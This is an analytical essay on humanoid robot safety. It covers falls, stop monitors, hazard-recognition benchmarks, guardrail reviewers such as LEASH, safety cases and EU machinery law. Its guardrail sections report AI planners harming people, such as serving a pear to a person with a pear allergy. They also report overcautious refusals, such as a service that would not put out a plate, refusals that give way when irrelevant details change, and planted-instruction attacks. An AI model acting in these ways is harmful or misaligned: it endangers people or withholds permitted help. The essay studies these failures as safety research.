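Padding spreads the force over a larger area. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) tested a protective covering on a life-size humanoid that slipped, tripped or lost power. The covering reduced the area of the robot's surface under more than 10 million pascals of pressure from 675 to 143 square centimetres, and the robot still worked after every fall. But 10 million pascals is about four times the limit for brief pressure on a person's chest, so a fall that doesn't damage the robot can still injure someone.

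Controlled falls have the same weakness. *SafeFall* (2025) trained a humanoid in simulation to protect itself as it falls, for example by twisting at the waist and putting out an arm. Over more than 5,000 simulated falls, this reduced the peak contact force by 68%. The training rewarded the robot for avoiding damage to itself, but a suddenly extended arm could hit a bystander. A controlled fall also needs power, so it doesn't help if the battery connection fails. A version that steered the robot away from people would protect them better.

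Learned stop monitors are meant to prevent the fall. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict whether a G1 could stop safely if commanded to at that moment. They recorded the robot as it took an object from a conveyor cart, walked and put the object down. They loaded the recorded postures into a simulator, triggered a stop from each one, and noted whether the robot reached a stable stance without falling or hitting anything. They trained the network on the results, adding examples from situations it had misjudged. The robot can stop early when the network predicts that a stop is about to become unsafe.

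On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor missed 5.9% of the unsafe states and raised false alarms in 30.0% of the safe ones. In simulation, its accuracy on unsafe states fell from 88.8% to 74.7% when the floor had more friction than in training, which is a concern for a robot that might walk from polished concrete onto a rubber mat.

Sun and colleagues argue that the monitor meets the requirements of SIL 2 at a cautious setting, where it recognised over 99% of unsafe states in simulation. This claim is too strong. The monitor recognised only 62% of safe states at that setting, and its accuracy on simulated states is not a failure rate for a complete safety function, which would also include the computer, the sensors and the stop itself. In a later paper with three of the same authors, Ding and colleagues write that such a monitor could reduce the remaining risk but does not by itself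 support certification.

The monitor is also less informative about falls than its purpose suggests, because in most of the unsafe states in this task the robot's legs stayed still and its upper body hit something during the stop. The stop brings the robot to a standing posture with both arms raised beside its body, which works with an empty gripper but would be a bad way to stop while holding scalding tea. A general-purpose robot would need different stopping postures for different loads, and a monitor trained on each of them.

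The last remedy is to keep people out of the way. The example robot can reach at least 1.6 metres from its feet as it falls, and further with its arms out. Keeping people 2.4 metres away would cover this reach while the robot walks, but it can still lose its balance when standing. It should therefore kneel or hang from a support before anyone walks up to reset it.

How far each remedy is enough against falls depends on the deployment stage:

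| Remedy | Test cell | Warehouse | Care home | Private home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping people away | Enough | Enough in closed-off aisles | Impractical | Impractical |
| Stable wheeled base | Unnecessary | Enough on level floors | Enough on level floors | Enough on one level floor |
| Lighter or padded body | Protects the robot | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Controlled fall | Protects the robot | Unproven for bystanders | Unproven for bystanders | Unproven for bystanders |
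| Learned stop monitor | Useful to develop | Helps with fixed tasks | Not enough | Not enough |

In the warehouse, managers can close an aisle with light curtains while a walking robot works there, much as Siemens did with its cell. If workers share the aisle, a wheeled base is better. The care home can't keep people away from a robot whose job is to bring them things, but the home's lifts and level floors suit a wheeled base.

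Homes with stairs are the hardest case. None of these remedies alone makes a 60-kilogram walking robot safe beside a small child, and the published tests do not show that combining several would. Until someone shows that a combination works, a maker could sell a wheeled version that stays on one floor, or a much smaller walking robot that carries lighter things.

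## Understanding instructions and recognising danger

A robot can move slowly, stop in time and stay upright, and still cause harm by doing exactly what someone asked. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of putting a metal cup in a microwave to heat it. The robot makes the same movements as it would with a china cup and touches nobody, but the metal could start a fire. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 controlled a robot arm. A person mentioned a pear allergy, and in the next round the arm put a pear on the plate.

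Both cases are about semantic safety, which depends on what things mean as well as on how the robot moves. Sometimes the robot can do the task safely by taking more care. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues point out that a robot putting coffee next to a laptop can carry the cup around the laptop instead of over it, but that no route makes it safe to microwave a metal cup. The robot therefore has to decide whether to do a task before it decides how.

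Semantic safety requires at least six protective capabilities:

| Capability | Example |
|---|---|
| Recognising a hazard | Knowing that a blanket could catch fire on a heater |
| Obeying the limits of its body | Leaving a 15-kilogram suitcase on the floor, because its arms can lift only 10 |
| Noticing people | Seeing that a toddler has come to stand beside the table |
| Judging feasibility | Expecting to drop a wet glass bowl that it can't grip well |
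| Asking for help | Asking which of two unlabelled bottles contains the bleach |
| Declining | Refusing to bring a child a bottle of tablets |

A robot that recognises a hazard may still fail to act on it, so a test of one capability is weak evidence about the others.

### What models knew about danger in 2025

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested several of these capabilities with ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark from Google DeepMind. It has three parts:

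- The injury part has 319 short written scenarios, based on reports from US hospital emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from a grandmother's pill case in their mouth. The model answers multiple-choice questions about the likeliest injury, its severity, and whether a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother, would help.
- The video part has 287 computer-generated clips, each 5 to 10 seconds long, most of which show a safe situation becoming unsafe. The model has to identify the risk and the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury.
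- The constraint part has 164 images, each with a rule about the robot's body or task, such as a maximum load. The model has to point to the objects it may handle. Pointing to a forbidden one counts as a violation.

Five people answered the questions about each written scenario and each video, and the researchers discarded cases where these five disagreed too much. The leading models of September 2025 were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

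| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Naming the likeliest injury from text | 92.3% correct on average for the three leading models |
| Judging from text whether an injury would be severe | 88.7% on average for the same models |
| Judging how an action would change the risk | 74% for the top models |
| Recognising risks in video | 27 points lower than in text for Claude Opus 4.1, 40 points lower for GPT-5 |
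| Obeying constraints | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The models did best on questions about written descriptions of accidents, which are the least like a robot's work. A robot has to recognise danger through its cameras and predict the effects of its own actions, and the models did much worse at both. Even the 74% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always answered "no effect" would have scored 38%.

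Smaller models generally did worse, which matters because a walking robot may need a small, fast model on board. However, after Jindal and colleagues trained an earlier Gemini Robotics reasoning model on only 200 examples, it had the lowest rate of constraint violations of any model. They made the training examples the same way as the test images, so some of the improvement may not carry over to a real kitchen.

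### Gemini Robotics ER 2

Newer models score much higher. Google's launch post for Gemini Robotics ER 2, its reasoning model from July 2026, charts two safety tests. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, an article for a company that sells customer-service AI, gives the figures from the chart:

| Test | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
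| Following safety instructions | 47.2% | 97.9% | 95.9% | 91.4% |
| Human proximity (1 metre) | 51.1% | 93.0% | 77.1% | 83.4% |

Google says the first test measures whether a model respects physical constraints while it reasons. This test is similar to the constraint part of ASIMOV-2.0, though the scores may not be directly comparable.

ER 1.6 had weak results, although Google had introduced it in April 2026 as "our safest robotics model to date". That description may have been accurate, but Google was comparing the model only with its own earlier ones, so such marketing can mislead.

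The proximity score is also too low to rely on. If the 7% of errors were all missed people, a robot that met 50 people a day would miss three or four of them. Even a correct detection could come too late. According to Utomo, ER 2's streaming interface accepts at most one image per second, and a person at normal walking speed covers 1.6 metres in that time. Someone could be outside the one-metre zone in one image and touch the robot before the next.

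Google DeepMind released a further benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with ER 2. It tests a model that is in charge of a robot, where ASIMOV-2.0 mostly tests one that answers questions. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the model has to:

1. refuse tasks that violate operational constraints;
2. intervene in critical events, for instance by stopping the robot when hardware fails or a person comes too close;
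3. avoid giving the vision-language-action model tasks that are impossible or too unfamiliar;
4. ask a human for help when an instruction or scene is unclear.

This covers most of the six capabilities. The main gap is hazard recognition, because a model can violate only the operational constraints that somebody has written down, and putting a blanket on a heater may not violate any of them.

As Utomo notes, the launch post contains no ASIMOV-Agentic scores. Google refers readers to a separate safety technical report for them. The scores in the table above come from the two older kinds of test, so they do not measure how often ER 2 asks for help when it should.

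The third requirement matters because the vision-language-action model often fails. Utomo reports that Gemini Robotics 2 picked up objects from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts, from a table in 68.4% and from the floor in 45.7%. A reasoning model that judged feasibility well would be much less likely to have the robot pick up a glass vase from the floor than from a shelf.

Parada presents the newer Gemini Robotics 2.5 as improving safety, dexterity and reliability, and InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) describes it in similar terms. Neither description includes a failure rate that an analyst could use. In any case, Gemini Robotics 2.5 only carries out steps, so the reasoning model's results are more relevant to whether the robot would put the blanket on the heater.

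### Testing what a robot does

Zhu and colleagues built RoboRisk, a benchmark that scores a robot's actions. It has 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks for a real robot arm. They cover five kinds of danger:

- The request itself is harmful, such as putting a phone in water.
- The request is fine, but the obvious way to carry it out is dangerous, such as moving a cup across a laptop.
- Something unexpected happens partway through, such as a cat jumping into a laundry basket just as the robot brings a dumbbell to it.
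- The robot encounters instructions that do not come from its user.
- The danger depends on something earlier, such as the fact that a pan has been on the heat.

People judged each run as harmful, safe and successful, or safe but incomplete. "Harmful" includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, so the harm rate is not an injury rate.

The team tested general-purpose AI models as planners, which means that they chose the arm's actions. It then repeated the tests with LEASH, which adds a written safety policy and a separate reviewer. The planner reads the policy, and the reviewer, a faster AI model, uses it to check the robot's plans against camera images at three points:

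1. Before the task starts, the reviewer checks the instruction and can end the task.
2. Before each action, it can block the action and make the planner propose another.
3. Before the robot opens its gripper or pours something, it checks again, even in the middle of a longer movement.

Each time, the reviewer gives a safety score between 0 and 1, and the software blocks anything that does not exceed a threshold. The table shows how often runs were harmful:

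| Planner | Simulation, alone | Simulation, with LEASH | Real arm, alone | Real arm, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

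The simulated results are good evidence that LEASH helps. If GPT-6 Astra with LEASH caused harm in one run out of 100 on average, it would have about a 6% chance of completing all 276 runs without causing harm, assuming the runs were independent. The results from the real arm are much weaker evidence. A robot that caused harm in one run out of ten on average would still have a 25% chance of completing 13 runs without causing harm.

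The study does not show how much of the improvement comes from the reviewer. In simulation, the reviewer's first check blocked only about half of the harmful requests, and the planner, which had also read the policy, refused the rest. The policy alone might therefore account for much of the benefit. Giving the planner the policy without a reviewer would have separated the two effects, but Zhu and colleagues considered a full test of each component too expensive.

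LEASH also has gaps. Its third check covers only opening the gripper and pouring, so it would not detect a new danger that arose while the example robot was walking with a cup of tea. Some of the remaining harm came from clumsy movement, which a check on meaning cannot prevent. GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 both hit the table when controlling the real arm in tests.

### Too much caution around people

A robot that never moved would have a harm rate of zero, so Zhu and colleagues also counted safe successes. LEASH raised this number for every planner. But the four best planners on the real arm each succeeded in 11 of the 13 tasks, and all four failed the same two, which required moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. The planners usually either never started the necessary movement or moved the knife away from the person. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined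 such tasks in simulation.

This suggests that the example robot might refuse to hand over a cup of tea, especially if its maker has tested it only in simulation. Refusing is much safer than dropping the cup, but a care home would soon stop using a robot that couldn't hand anything over.

Dream Labs' robot-control service, which Zhu and colleagues tested in simulation, is a more extreme case. It caused no harm in 39 runs but succeeded in only 28.2% of them. After a user mentioned a peanut allergy, it would not even put out a plate.

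*Tripwire* (2026) measures the same trade-off when a person gets in the way. An AI agent supervises the robot and writes interrupts, small checks that can halt a movement, for instance when a person is at the gripper. Over 168 scenes, one robot-control model touched the person in 86 when it worked alone, in 66 with an ordinary supervising agent and in 32 (19%) with the interrupts. In another 42% of the scenes with interrupts, the robot neither touched the person nor finished its task. With nobody in the way, it failed to finish in 27%.

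### The case for a separate guardrail

LEASH's reviewer is a guardrail module, software that checks the planner's proposed actions and can block them. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, argues that a robot's plans must be checked while it works because nobody can test every situation in advance.

A separate module has several advantages over having the planner check its own plans. It has no task to finish, so it only has to assess whether a plan is dangerous. Engineers can test it by itself and read a record of its decisions. They can also use it with a planner they did not build and cannot retrain. In RoboRisk, it added less than 2% to the time for a task and less than 1% to the cost.

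Some guardrails do most of their work before the robot moves. The one that Sosa Guzmán and colleagues built has four steps:

1. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, looks at one picture of the scene and the instruction, and decides whether to reject the task.
2. If it accepts the task, it lists pairs of objects that could be dangerous together and the position to avoid. For example, the coffee must not be above the laptop.
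3. Ordinary software finds both objects with a depth camera and marks the forbidden space, in this case a column of air above the laptop.
4. A motion filter steers the cup around that space.

Only the first two steps need a broad understanding of the world. Once the model has identified the hazard, conventional software can keep the cup away from the laptop. But the software can't avoid a hazard that the model has missed, and the model assesses the scene only at the start. If someone put a laptop in the robot's path a minute later, this guardrail would not react.

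### Does a guardrail need to understand everything?

To stop the example robot from putting a blanket on a heater, a guardrail has to recognise the heater and predict that the blanket could burn. To protect someone with an allergy, it has to identify what is in the food. A general-purpose robot accepts almost any request, so its guardrail needs almost as much understanding as its planner. A small guardrail may lack this understanding, while a large one may be too slow and may miss the same hazards as the planner.

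The best reply is that finding a fault in a plan is easier than making a good plan, and RoboRisk gives some evidence for this. GPT-6 Luna was the worst planner in the simulated tests, with a harm rate of 61.2%. But when it reviewed GPT-6 Astra's plans, none of the 276 runs caused harm, and 88.4% were safe and successful, compared with 80.8% with the usual reviewer. This evidence is inconclusive because GPT-6 Astra had the written policy and might have avoided most of the harm without a reviewer. GPT-6 Luna also took about 20 seconds per check, and a task needed at least ten checks, so reviewing added more than three minutes to each task.

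Shared blind spots are a more serious problem than size. For example, suppose the planner proposes a harmful plan in 10% of dangerous situations and the guardrail misses 5% of harmful plans. If their mistakes are unrelated, a harmful plan gets through in 0.5% of those situations. But if both models learned from similar data and the guardrail misses half of the planner's harmful plans, one gets through in 5% of those situations, ten times as often. A maker should therefore test the guardrail on the planner's actual mistakes as well as on a general list of hazards.

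The results also depend heavily on how engineers set up the guardrail. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues compared an ordinary prompt with their own toolset, which makes a model choose from a fixed set of safety functions:

| Model | Hazards missed, ordinary prompt | Hazards missed, toolset | Tasks wrongly rejected, ordinary prompt | Tasks wrongly rejected, toolset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 7.5% | 79.8% | 0% |
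| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 13.2% | 41.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 23.6% | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |

The toolset made GPT-4o much better and Gemini Robotics ER 2 much worse. The share of missed hazards rose for four of the seven models in the study and fell for three. If an engineer replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, the guardrail could miss several times as many hazards, even though the engineer might expect it to improve.

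People will not tolerate many wrong rejections. If a home robot does 100 tasks a day and its guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of them, it will refuse about one harmless request a day, giving the owner a reason to switch the guardrail off.

### From chat to robot

A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still carry them out when it controls a robot, as in the Physical AI Safety Institute's example of Claude photographing confidential material. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports a related gap in drone control, where models that excel at writing code often do poorly on physical safety.

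Refusals can also depend on how a task is framed and on details irrelevant to the danger. In *Refusals That Bend*, Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini Robotics ER 2 a set of written safety rules and 1,121 unsafe tasks. It refused 846 of them (75%), although it had scored 97.9% on Google's own test of safety instructions. It stopped refusing about a fifth of those 846 tasks when irrelevant details changed. Its refusals were least stable when the hazard came only from the combination of the request and the room, as with the blanket and the heater.

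Deliberate attacks are harder still to assess. In RoboRisk, only one planted instruction succeeded against the stronger planners. But *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes other studies in which attacks on robot-controlling models, including recent ones, usually succeeded. The adversarial actors in Sinha and colleagues' list of risks can keep trying, so a low harm rate on a benchmark's fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of protection against them.

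### Google DeepMind's layers

Google DeepMind uses semantic, physical and operational safeguards rather than relying on the model's judgement alone. It compares them to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident happens only if a hazard passes through all of the slices. For the tea task, a semantic safeguard might be recognising that the person in the chair is a toddler. A physical one might be a limit on the arm's speed, and an operational one might be a rule that a carer stays in the room.

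The comparison is useful as long as the protections do not all fail together. One cause can defeat several of them, as with the paired failures in the earlier ranking. For example, a dark room could prevent both the robot and the carer from seeing the toddler.

Some dangers also have only one layer. With the blanket and the heater, the semantic safeguard is the only one unless someone is watching.

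Google DeepMind does not guarantee the robot's ability to stop for people as a safety-rated system, so in a hazard analysis it can supplement a certified stop but not replace one.

### What a hazard analysis can credit

Semantic safeguards deserve some credit because they address dangers that speed limits and emergency stops cannot. That credit should be the reduction in accident frequency measured on the complete robot, with its actual planner, policy and guardrail. Eide and Holt similarly call ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, arguing that it tests a model's behaviour but does not certify the whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

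In simulation, LEASH cut the harm rate by a factor of about 13 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 5 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.6 for Gemini 4 Argon. In the earlier ranking, misheard instructions caused 100 injury-causing fires a year per 100,000 private homes. If a guardrail reduced these fires by the same factors, about 8, 21 or 64 would remain. Nobody has shown that the factors apply to fires, but even 8 a year would be too many if the guardrail were the only protection.

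A severe scenario therefore needs at least one safeguard that still works when the model misunderstands the situation. The installer could mark the heater's position on the robot's map, and the low-level controllers could then keep the robot's hands half a metre away. This divides the work in the same way as Sosa Guzmán and colleagues' guardrail, except that a person identifies the hazard once and can check the result. The map would be wrong if someone moved a portable heater, so the robot's maker might also require a heater that switches itself off when something covers it.

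How much a robot reduces risk by asking for help depends on who can answer. A care home has a nurse, but in a private home the only person available may be the child who asked for the tablets. The analyst should therefore assume that asking for help in a private home prevents no harm unless the robot can reach a responsible adult.

Without further evidence, the analyst should give no credit for a model's good behaviour in chat, and should not assume that the model can resist a determined attacker or that a planner and its guardrail fail independently. A maker can test for independence by collecting a few hundred of the planner's harmful plans and counting how many the guardrail lets through.

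## Whether existing safeguards cover a new task, place or user

A maker that has tested its safeguards in one setting will want to rely on them in the next. Repeating the whole hazard analysis after every change would be slow, and many changes are harmless. A robot that safely carries tea in lidded cups can almost certainly carry coffee in the same cups, but other changes that look just as small are much more dangerous.

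### The reuse argument

Makers seldom write out their reasons for keeping old safeguards, but the argument needs four premises:

1. The safeguards were sufficient for the old use.
2. The new use adds no hazard.
3. The assumptions behind each safeguard still hold.
4. The evidence from the old use applies to the new conditions.

If all four are true, as they are for coffee, the safeguards are probably sufficient for the new use too. To see how each can fail, suppose the example robot has spent a year in a care home without injuring anyone. It brings residents tea in lidded cups, stays on the ground floor and takes its orders from trained staff.

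A carer then asks the robot to heat some soup. The second premise fails, because staff always boiled the kettle and the robot has never used a source of heat. It could now put a metal bowl in the microwave or let a pan boil dry. The premise is also too weak. Carrying soup adds no new hazard, since hot liquid was already on the list, but an open bowl spills more easily than a lidded cup. The premise should be that the new use adds no hazard and increases no existing risk.

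Next, a resident upstairs wants tea. The hazards are familiar, since the robot could always fall or drop a cup, but the third premise fails. The stop command works only if the robot can balance wherever it stops, which is much harder with its feet on two different steps. The estimate of a fall's energy is for a level floor. From the top of a flight 2.6 metres high, a fall could release about 2,000 joules instead of 470, and the robot could hit someone at the bottom who seemed to be well out of its reach.

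A visiting child who gives the robot orders exposes a problem with the first premise. Suppose the robot fetches whatever anyone clearly asks for, and in a year no carer has asked it to bring a resident bleach or somebody else's tablets. Its record is perfect, but its safeguards were never sufficient by themselves. Safety also depended on the staff's judgement about what to ask for, which nobody listed as a safeguard because nobody had installed it.

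Industrial safety standards rest on a similar unstated assumption, according to *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026), which assessed cleaning robots in a park and an underpass, and an assistant robot in a library. The standards apply to healthy working adults who have learned the risks of their workplace, and they cover harm only to individuals, not to groups. Children and elderly people in a public place may not know that a robot is dangerous, or be able to get out of its way.

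The last change is a new reasoning model. The task, place and users stay the same, but the fourth premise fails because much of the year's record is evidence about the old model. The old model may have happened to put the cup down before it answered a question, while the new one may talk with the cup still in the robot's hand. Training both models the same way would not rule this out. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, notes that the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns.

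A newer model can also make an old safeguard worse. In Sosa Guzmán and colleagues' guardrail tests, a toolset helped GPT-4o miss far fewer hazards but caused Gemini Robotics ER 2 to miss three times as many. Some of the year's evidence still applies after the update. Data on how fast the finger sensors drift is still useful, for example, because the model has little effect on them.

### A procedure for changes

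The four premises suggest a procedure:

1. Record what each safeguard assumes about the tasks, the place, the people present, the robot's autonomy, the supervision, and the robot's own hardware and software.
2. Before a change, list every difference between the old use and the new one under the same headings.
3. Check each assumption against that list. If nobody can confirm an assumption, treat it as false until someone has tested it.
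4. Rerun the affected part of the hazard analysis. This means every loss scenario that relied on a failed assumption, plus a fresh search for hazards in whatever is new.
5. Accept the change, restrict it, add safeguards or refuse it, and then update the record.

Engineers should do the first step when they design the safeguard, because an assumption that seems obvious then is easy to forget later. The Bristol team's assumption about lidded and bottled drinks weakened its analysis, but the team wrote it down, so anyone who later wanted the robot waiter to serve soup would see that the analysis didn't cover soup.

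Someone also has to notice each change. The maker knows when it updates the software, and a care home's manager knows when the robot starts work on another floor. But a user can give the robot a new task in an ordinary sentence that no engineer hears. The robot therefore has to do a small part of the procedure itself, comparing each request with the tasks that analysts have covered and asking or declining if none matches. The maker has to test this protective capability too.

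Experience with real robots supports relying on a procedure instead of a fixed checklist. Memmesheimer and colleagues ran a workshop and six on-site evaluations over three years, and found that few of their measurements could be compared directly across the three robots. They concluded that the procedure for choosing and documenting measurements does generalise.

### Heating soup, step by step

A small change, such as the soup request, can affect a lot. Suppose a full bowl has a mass of 0.6 kilograms, compared with 0.4 for the cup.

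| Safeguard for tea | What it assumes | With soup |
|---|---|---|
| A lid on the cup | People can drink through the lid | False, because nobody can eat soup through a lid |
| Staff make the drink | A person has judged how hot it is | False, because the robot does the heating |
| Fingers stay closed until something else has taken nearly all the weight | Whatever takes the weight holds it securely | False if the robot puts the bowl at the edge of a table |
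| Limit on arm speed | The load is at most 0.4 kilograms | False, but the limit falls only from 0.89 to 0.87 metres per second |
| Stop command | Nothing dangerous continues once the robot stands still | False, because a hob stays hot |
| Detecting people | The corridors are well lit | Still true |

The third row is easy to miss. A table can support the full weight of a bowl that is nearly half over its edge. The finger sensors would then indicate that it was safe to let go, but a light touch on the outer rim could tip soup into someone's lap.

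The analyst now reruns the affected part of the analysis, checking the robot's new command, to start heating, against STPA's four ways a command can be unsafe. If the robot never gives the command, or stops the heating too soon, harmful bacteria may survive in the soup. If it gives the command with a metal bowl in the microwave, it may start a fire. If it heats the soup for too long, the soup may boil over or scald the resident. If it starts the microwave before a carer has finished wiping the inside, it has probably misunderstood what the carer was doing, though a working door switch would prevent any injury.

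The analyst can also estimate how much an existing risk will grow. In the earlier invented example, about one uncovered hot drink in 3,000 scalds a frail resident, and ten lidded drinks a day cause 0.12 scalds a year. Five open bowls of soup a day would add 0.6 scalds a year, making the total six times as high. Covering the bowls while the robot carries them might cut that 0.6 to 0.06, if a lid works as well on a bowl as on a cup.

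The care home therefore shouldn't accept the change as it stands, but it shouldn't refuse it outright either, because most of the problems have cheap solutions. It could restrict the robot to a microwave that switches itself off and a set of marked bowls. It could also add a lid for the journey and a thermometer to check the soup. The robot would put the bowl in the middle of a table, never into someone's hands, and a carer would take off the lid, because steam can scald too. The home would not offer the service to residents who eat in an armchair without a table. The resulting task is much narrower than "heat some soup", and the robot would have to distinguish the two.

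### What a safety case records

A safety case keeps a lasting record of these assumptions. Engineers usually arrange it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, for instance that the robot can bring hot drinks to residents with acceptably low risk. Smaller claims support the main claim, and evidence supports each smaller claim. Beside each claim, the engineers write what it assumes and what would defeat it. A defeater can show that a claim is false, or only that the evidence no longer supports it.

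Part of a safety case for the tea might contain:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lids prevent 90% of scalds | Drop tests with full cups | Staff fit a lid every time | A spot check finds cups without lids |
| The robot lets go only when the person has the cup | Handover trials | The resident can lift a full cup | A resident develops a tremor |
| The robot refuses dangerous requests | Tests of the installed model | The model has not changed | A software update |

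The first two defeaters could show that the claims are false, so the right response to them is to restrict the service at once. The third, the update, only makes it uncertain whether the claims still hold, because the new model may refuse dangerous requests even more reliably. The maker can resolve that uncertainty by repeating the tests before it installs the update.

Khlaaf names safety cases and STPA as techniques that engineers need for safety problems that arise from complex interactions between subsystems. But a maker usually writes the safety case for its own product and wants the main claim to be true, so it may look harder for support than for defeaters. Listing a defeater also doesn't help if nobody watches for it, so the case should specify who carries out the spot check on lids and how often.

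### How automated driving expands an operating domain

Developers of automated vehicles have the same problem when they want to add a city or allow driving in the rain. A vehicle that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Lindland (2023), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, says that developers cannot transfer a solution to a new or expanded domain without an impact analysis. In this partial hazard analysis, developers look for the new risks so that they can address them.

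Lindland keeps the work manageable by dividing the domain into classes of road. Analysts choose stretches that represent the most complex risks of each class. They study the transitions between classes separately because risks can change sharply there, for instance where a vehicle leaves a freeway and meets pedestrians. The developers test the risks on a closed track and then on the road with a test driver. In the final validation, a safety driver rides along through every situation in the domain. If one mile of country freeway is like the next 50, a team that has mastered every condition in the first mile has, in Lindland's view, also validated the other 50.

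The article is an extract from a draft of Lindland's handbook, so it describes one practitioner's method rather than an industry rule. But the method would suit a care home well. Bedrooms, corridors and kitchens could be the classes, and doorsteps, lifts and stairs could be the transitions. If the home has 40 nearly identical bedrooms, a few could represent the rest.

Private homes are harder to divide up in this way than freeways, which engineers build to common standards, because people furnish their homes however they like. A robot's domain can also expand while the robot stays where it is. The soup request adds the hob to the analysis, even though the robot has worked in that kitchen for a year.

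### One assessment for each intended use

In 2023, Khlaaf proposed that developers of general-purpose AI models should carry out a risk assessment for each intended use. The proposal concerns models such as GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion, not robots. Khlaaf argues that evaluators cannot assess such a model without a defined operating domain, because of the "sheer number of applications". Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design under specific requirements rather than certifying a "generic" vehicle for every domain.

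Khlaaf suggests defining the domain through five categories: the application, the people involved, the points at which harm or an attack could enter the system, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the organisation's assets. Assessors have to consider every category, even those where they see no risk. For a robot, age and disability would usefully prompt an analyst to consider the toddler and the resident with a tremor. However, the list includes little about floors, furniture or lighting, so robot makers would have to add those.

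The main objection is that a general-purpose robot has too many uses to assess one at a time. At the pace of the HAZOP-UML studies, one person would need three to five years to assess 1,000 tasks. Khlaaf answers that assessors can start with the uses somebody actually intends instead of every conceivable task. That is reasonable for a company that puts a language model into one product. But people buy a general-purpose robot partly for tasks that nobody listed, and a strict version of the rule would forbid all of them.

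A better reply is to group tasks by hazard. Tasks involving tea, soup or a hot-water bottle could all belong to a group for hot liquids of up to one litre. Analysts would study the most dangerous task in each group, design safeguards for it and record the limits. A new task within those limits would then need no analysis of its own. Analysts would also have to study pairs of groups, because some dangers, such as a blanket on a heater, come from a combination. Twelve groups form 66 pairs, so there would be 78 analyses in all, or about three to five months' work at the same pace.

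Grouping has drawbacks too. Each request must go into the right group, and only the robot can put it there if nobody listed the task in advance. If the robot treats the blanket as an ordinary soft object, the safeguards for heat won't apply. Khlaaf also warns that the same risk can have different sources and consequences in different applications. For example, the risk from a hot drink is different for a warehouse worker and a toddler.

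Deployment stages and hazard groups work best together. There are only a few stages, so a maker can assess each one separately and use hazard groups within it. If a request fits no group, the robot should refer it to a responsible adult or decline it.

### When a change counts as a modification in EU law

Some changes have legal consequences. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. As EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, explains, it applies directly in every member state without national legislation. Under the regulation, a change is a "substantial modification" only if it meets four conditions:

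- Someone alters the machine, physically or digitally, after it has gone on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the alteration.
- The alteration affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It therefore requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

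In the care home, asking for soup, sending the robot upstairs and letting a child give orders all fail the first condition because they don't alter the machine. The new model is a digital alteration, but it fails the second condition if the maker planned the update. So none of the four changes would normally be a substantial modification, although each one invalidates the reuse argument.

The fourth condition is also a poor fit for AI. Suppose the care home installs another company's reasoning model, and the robot starts putting blankets on heaters. This is a new hazard that the maker did not plan for. But the remedy is probably a better model or a guardrail, and it is doubtful whether either counts as a protective device, let alone a measure for stability. The test in the Commission's 2021 proposal would have suited software much better. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*,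 it depended on whether the machine still complied with the essential safety requirements.

### Who becomes responsible

Anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for whatever the change affects. They must declare, on their sole responsibility, that the machine complies. According to the engineering company, they must also repeat the entire conformity assessment, from the risk assessment to the CE marking, the label that shows a product meets EU rules. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who legally become manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance.

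| Change | Substantial modification? | Who has the manufacturer's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| A carer asks for hot soup | No | The maker |
| The maker installs a planned update | No | The maker |
| The care home installs another company's model | Only if it meets all four conditions | The care home if it does, otherwise the maker |
| A distributor installs that model before delivery | It need not be | The distributor, if compliance might be affected |
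| A private owner installs it for personal use | Possibly | Not the owner |

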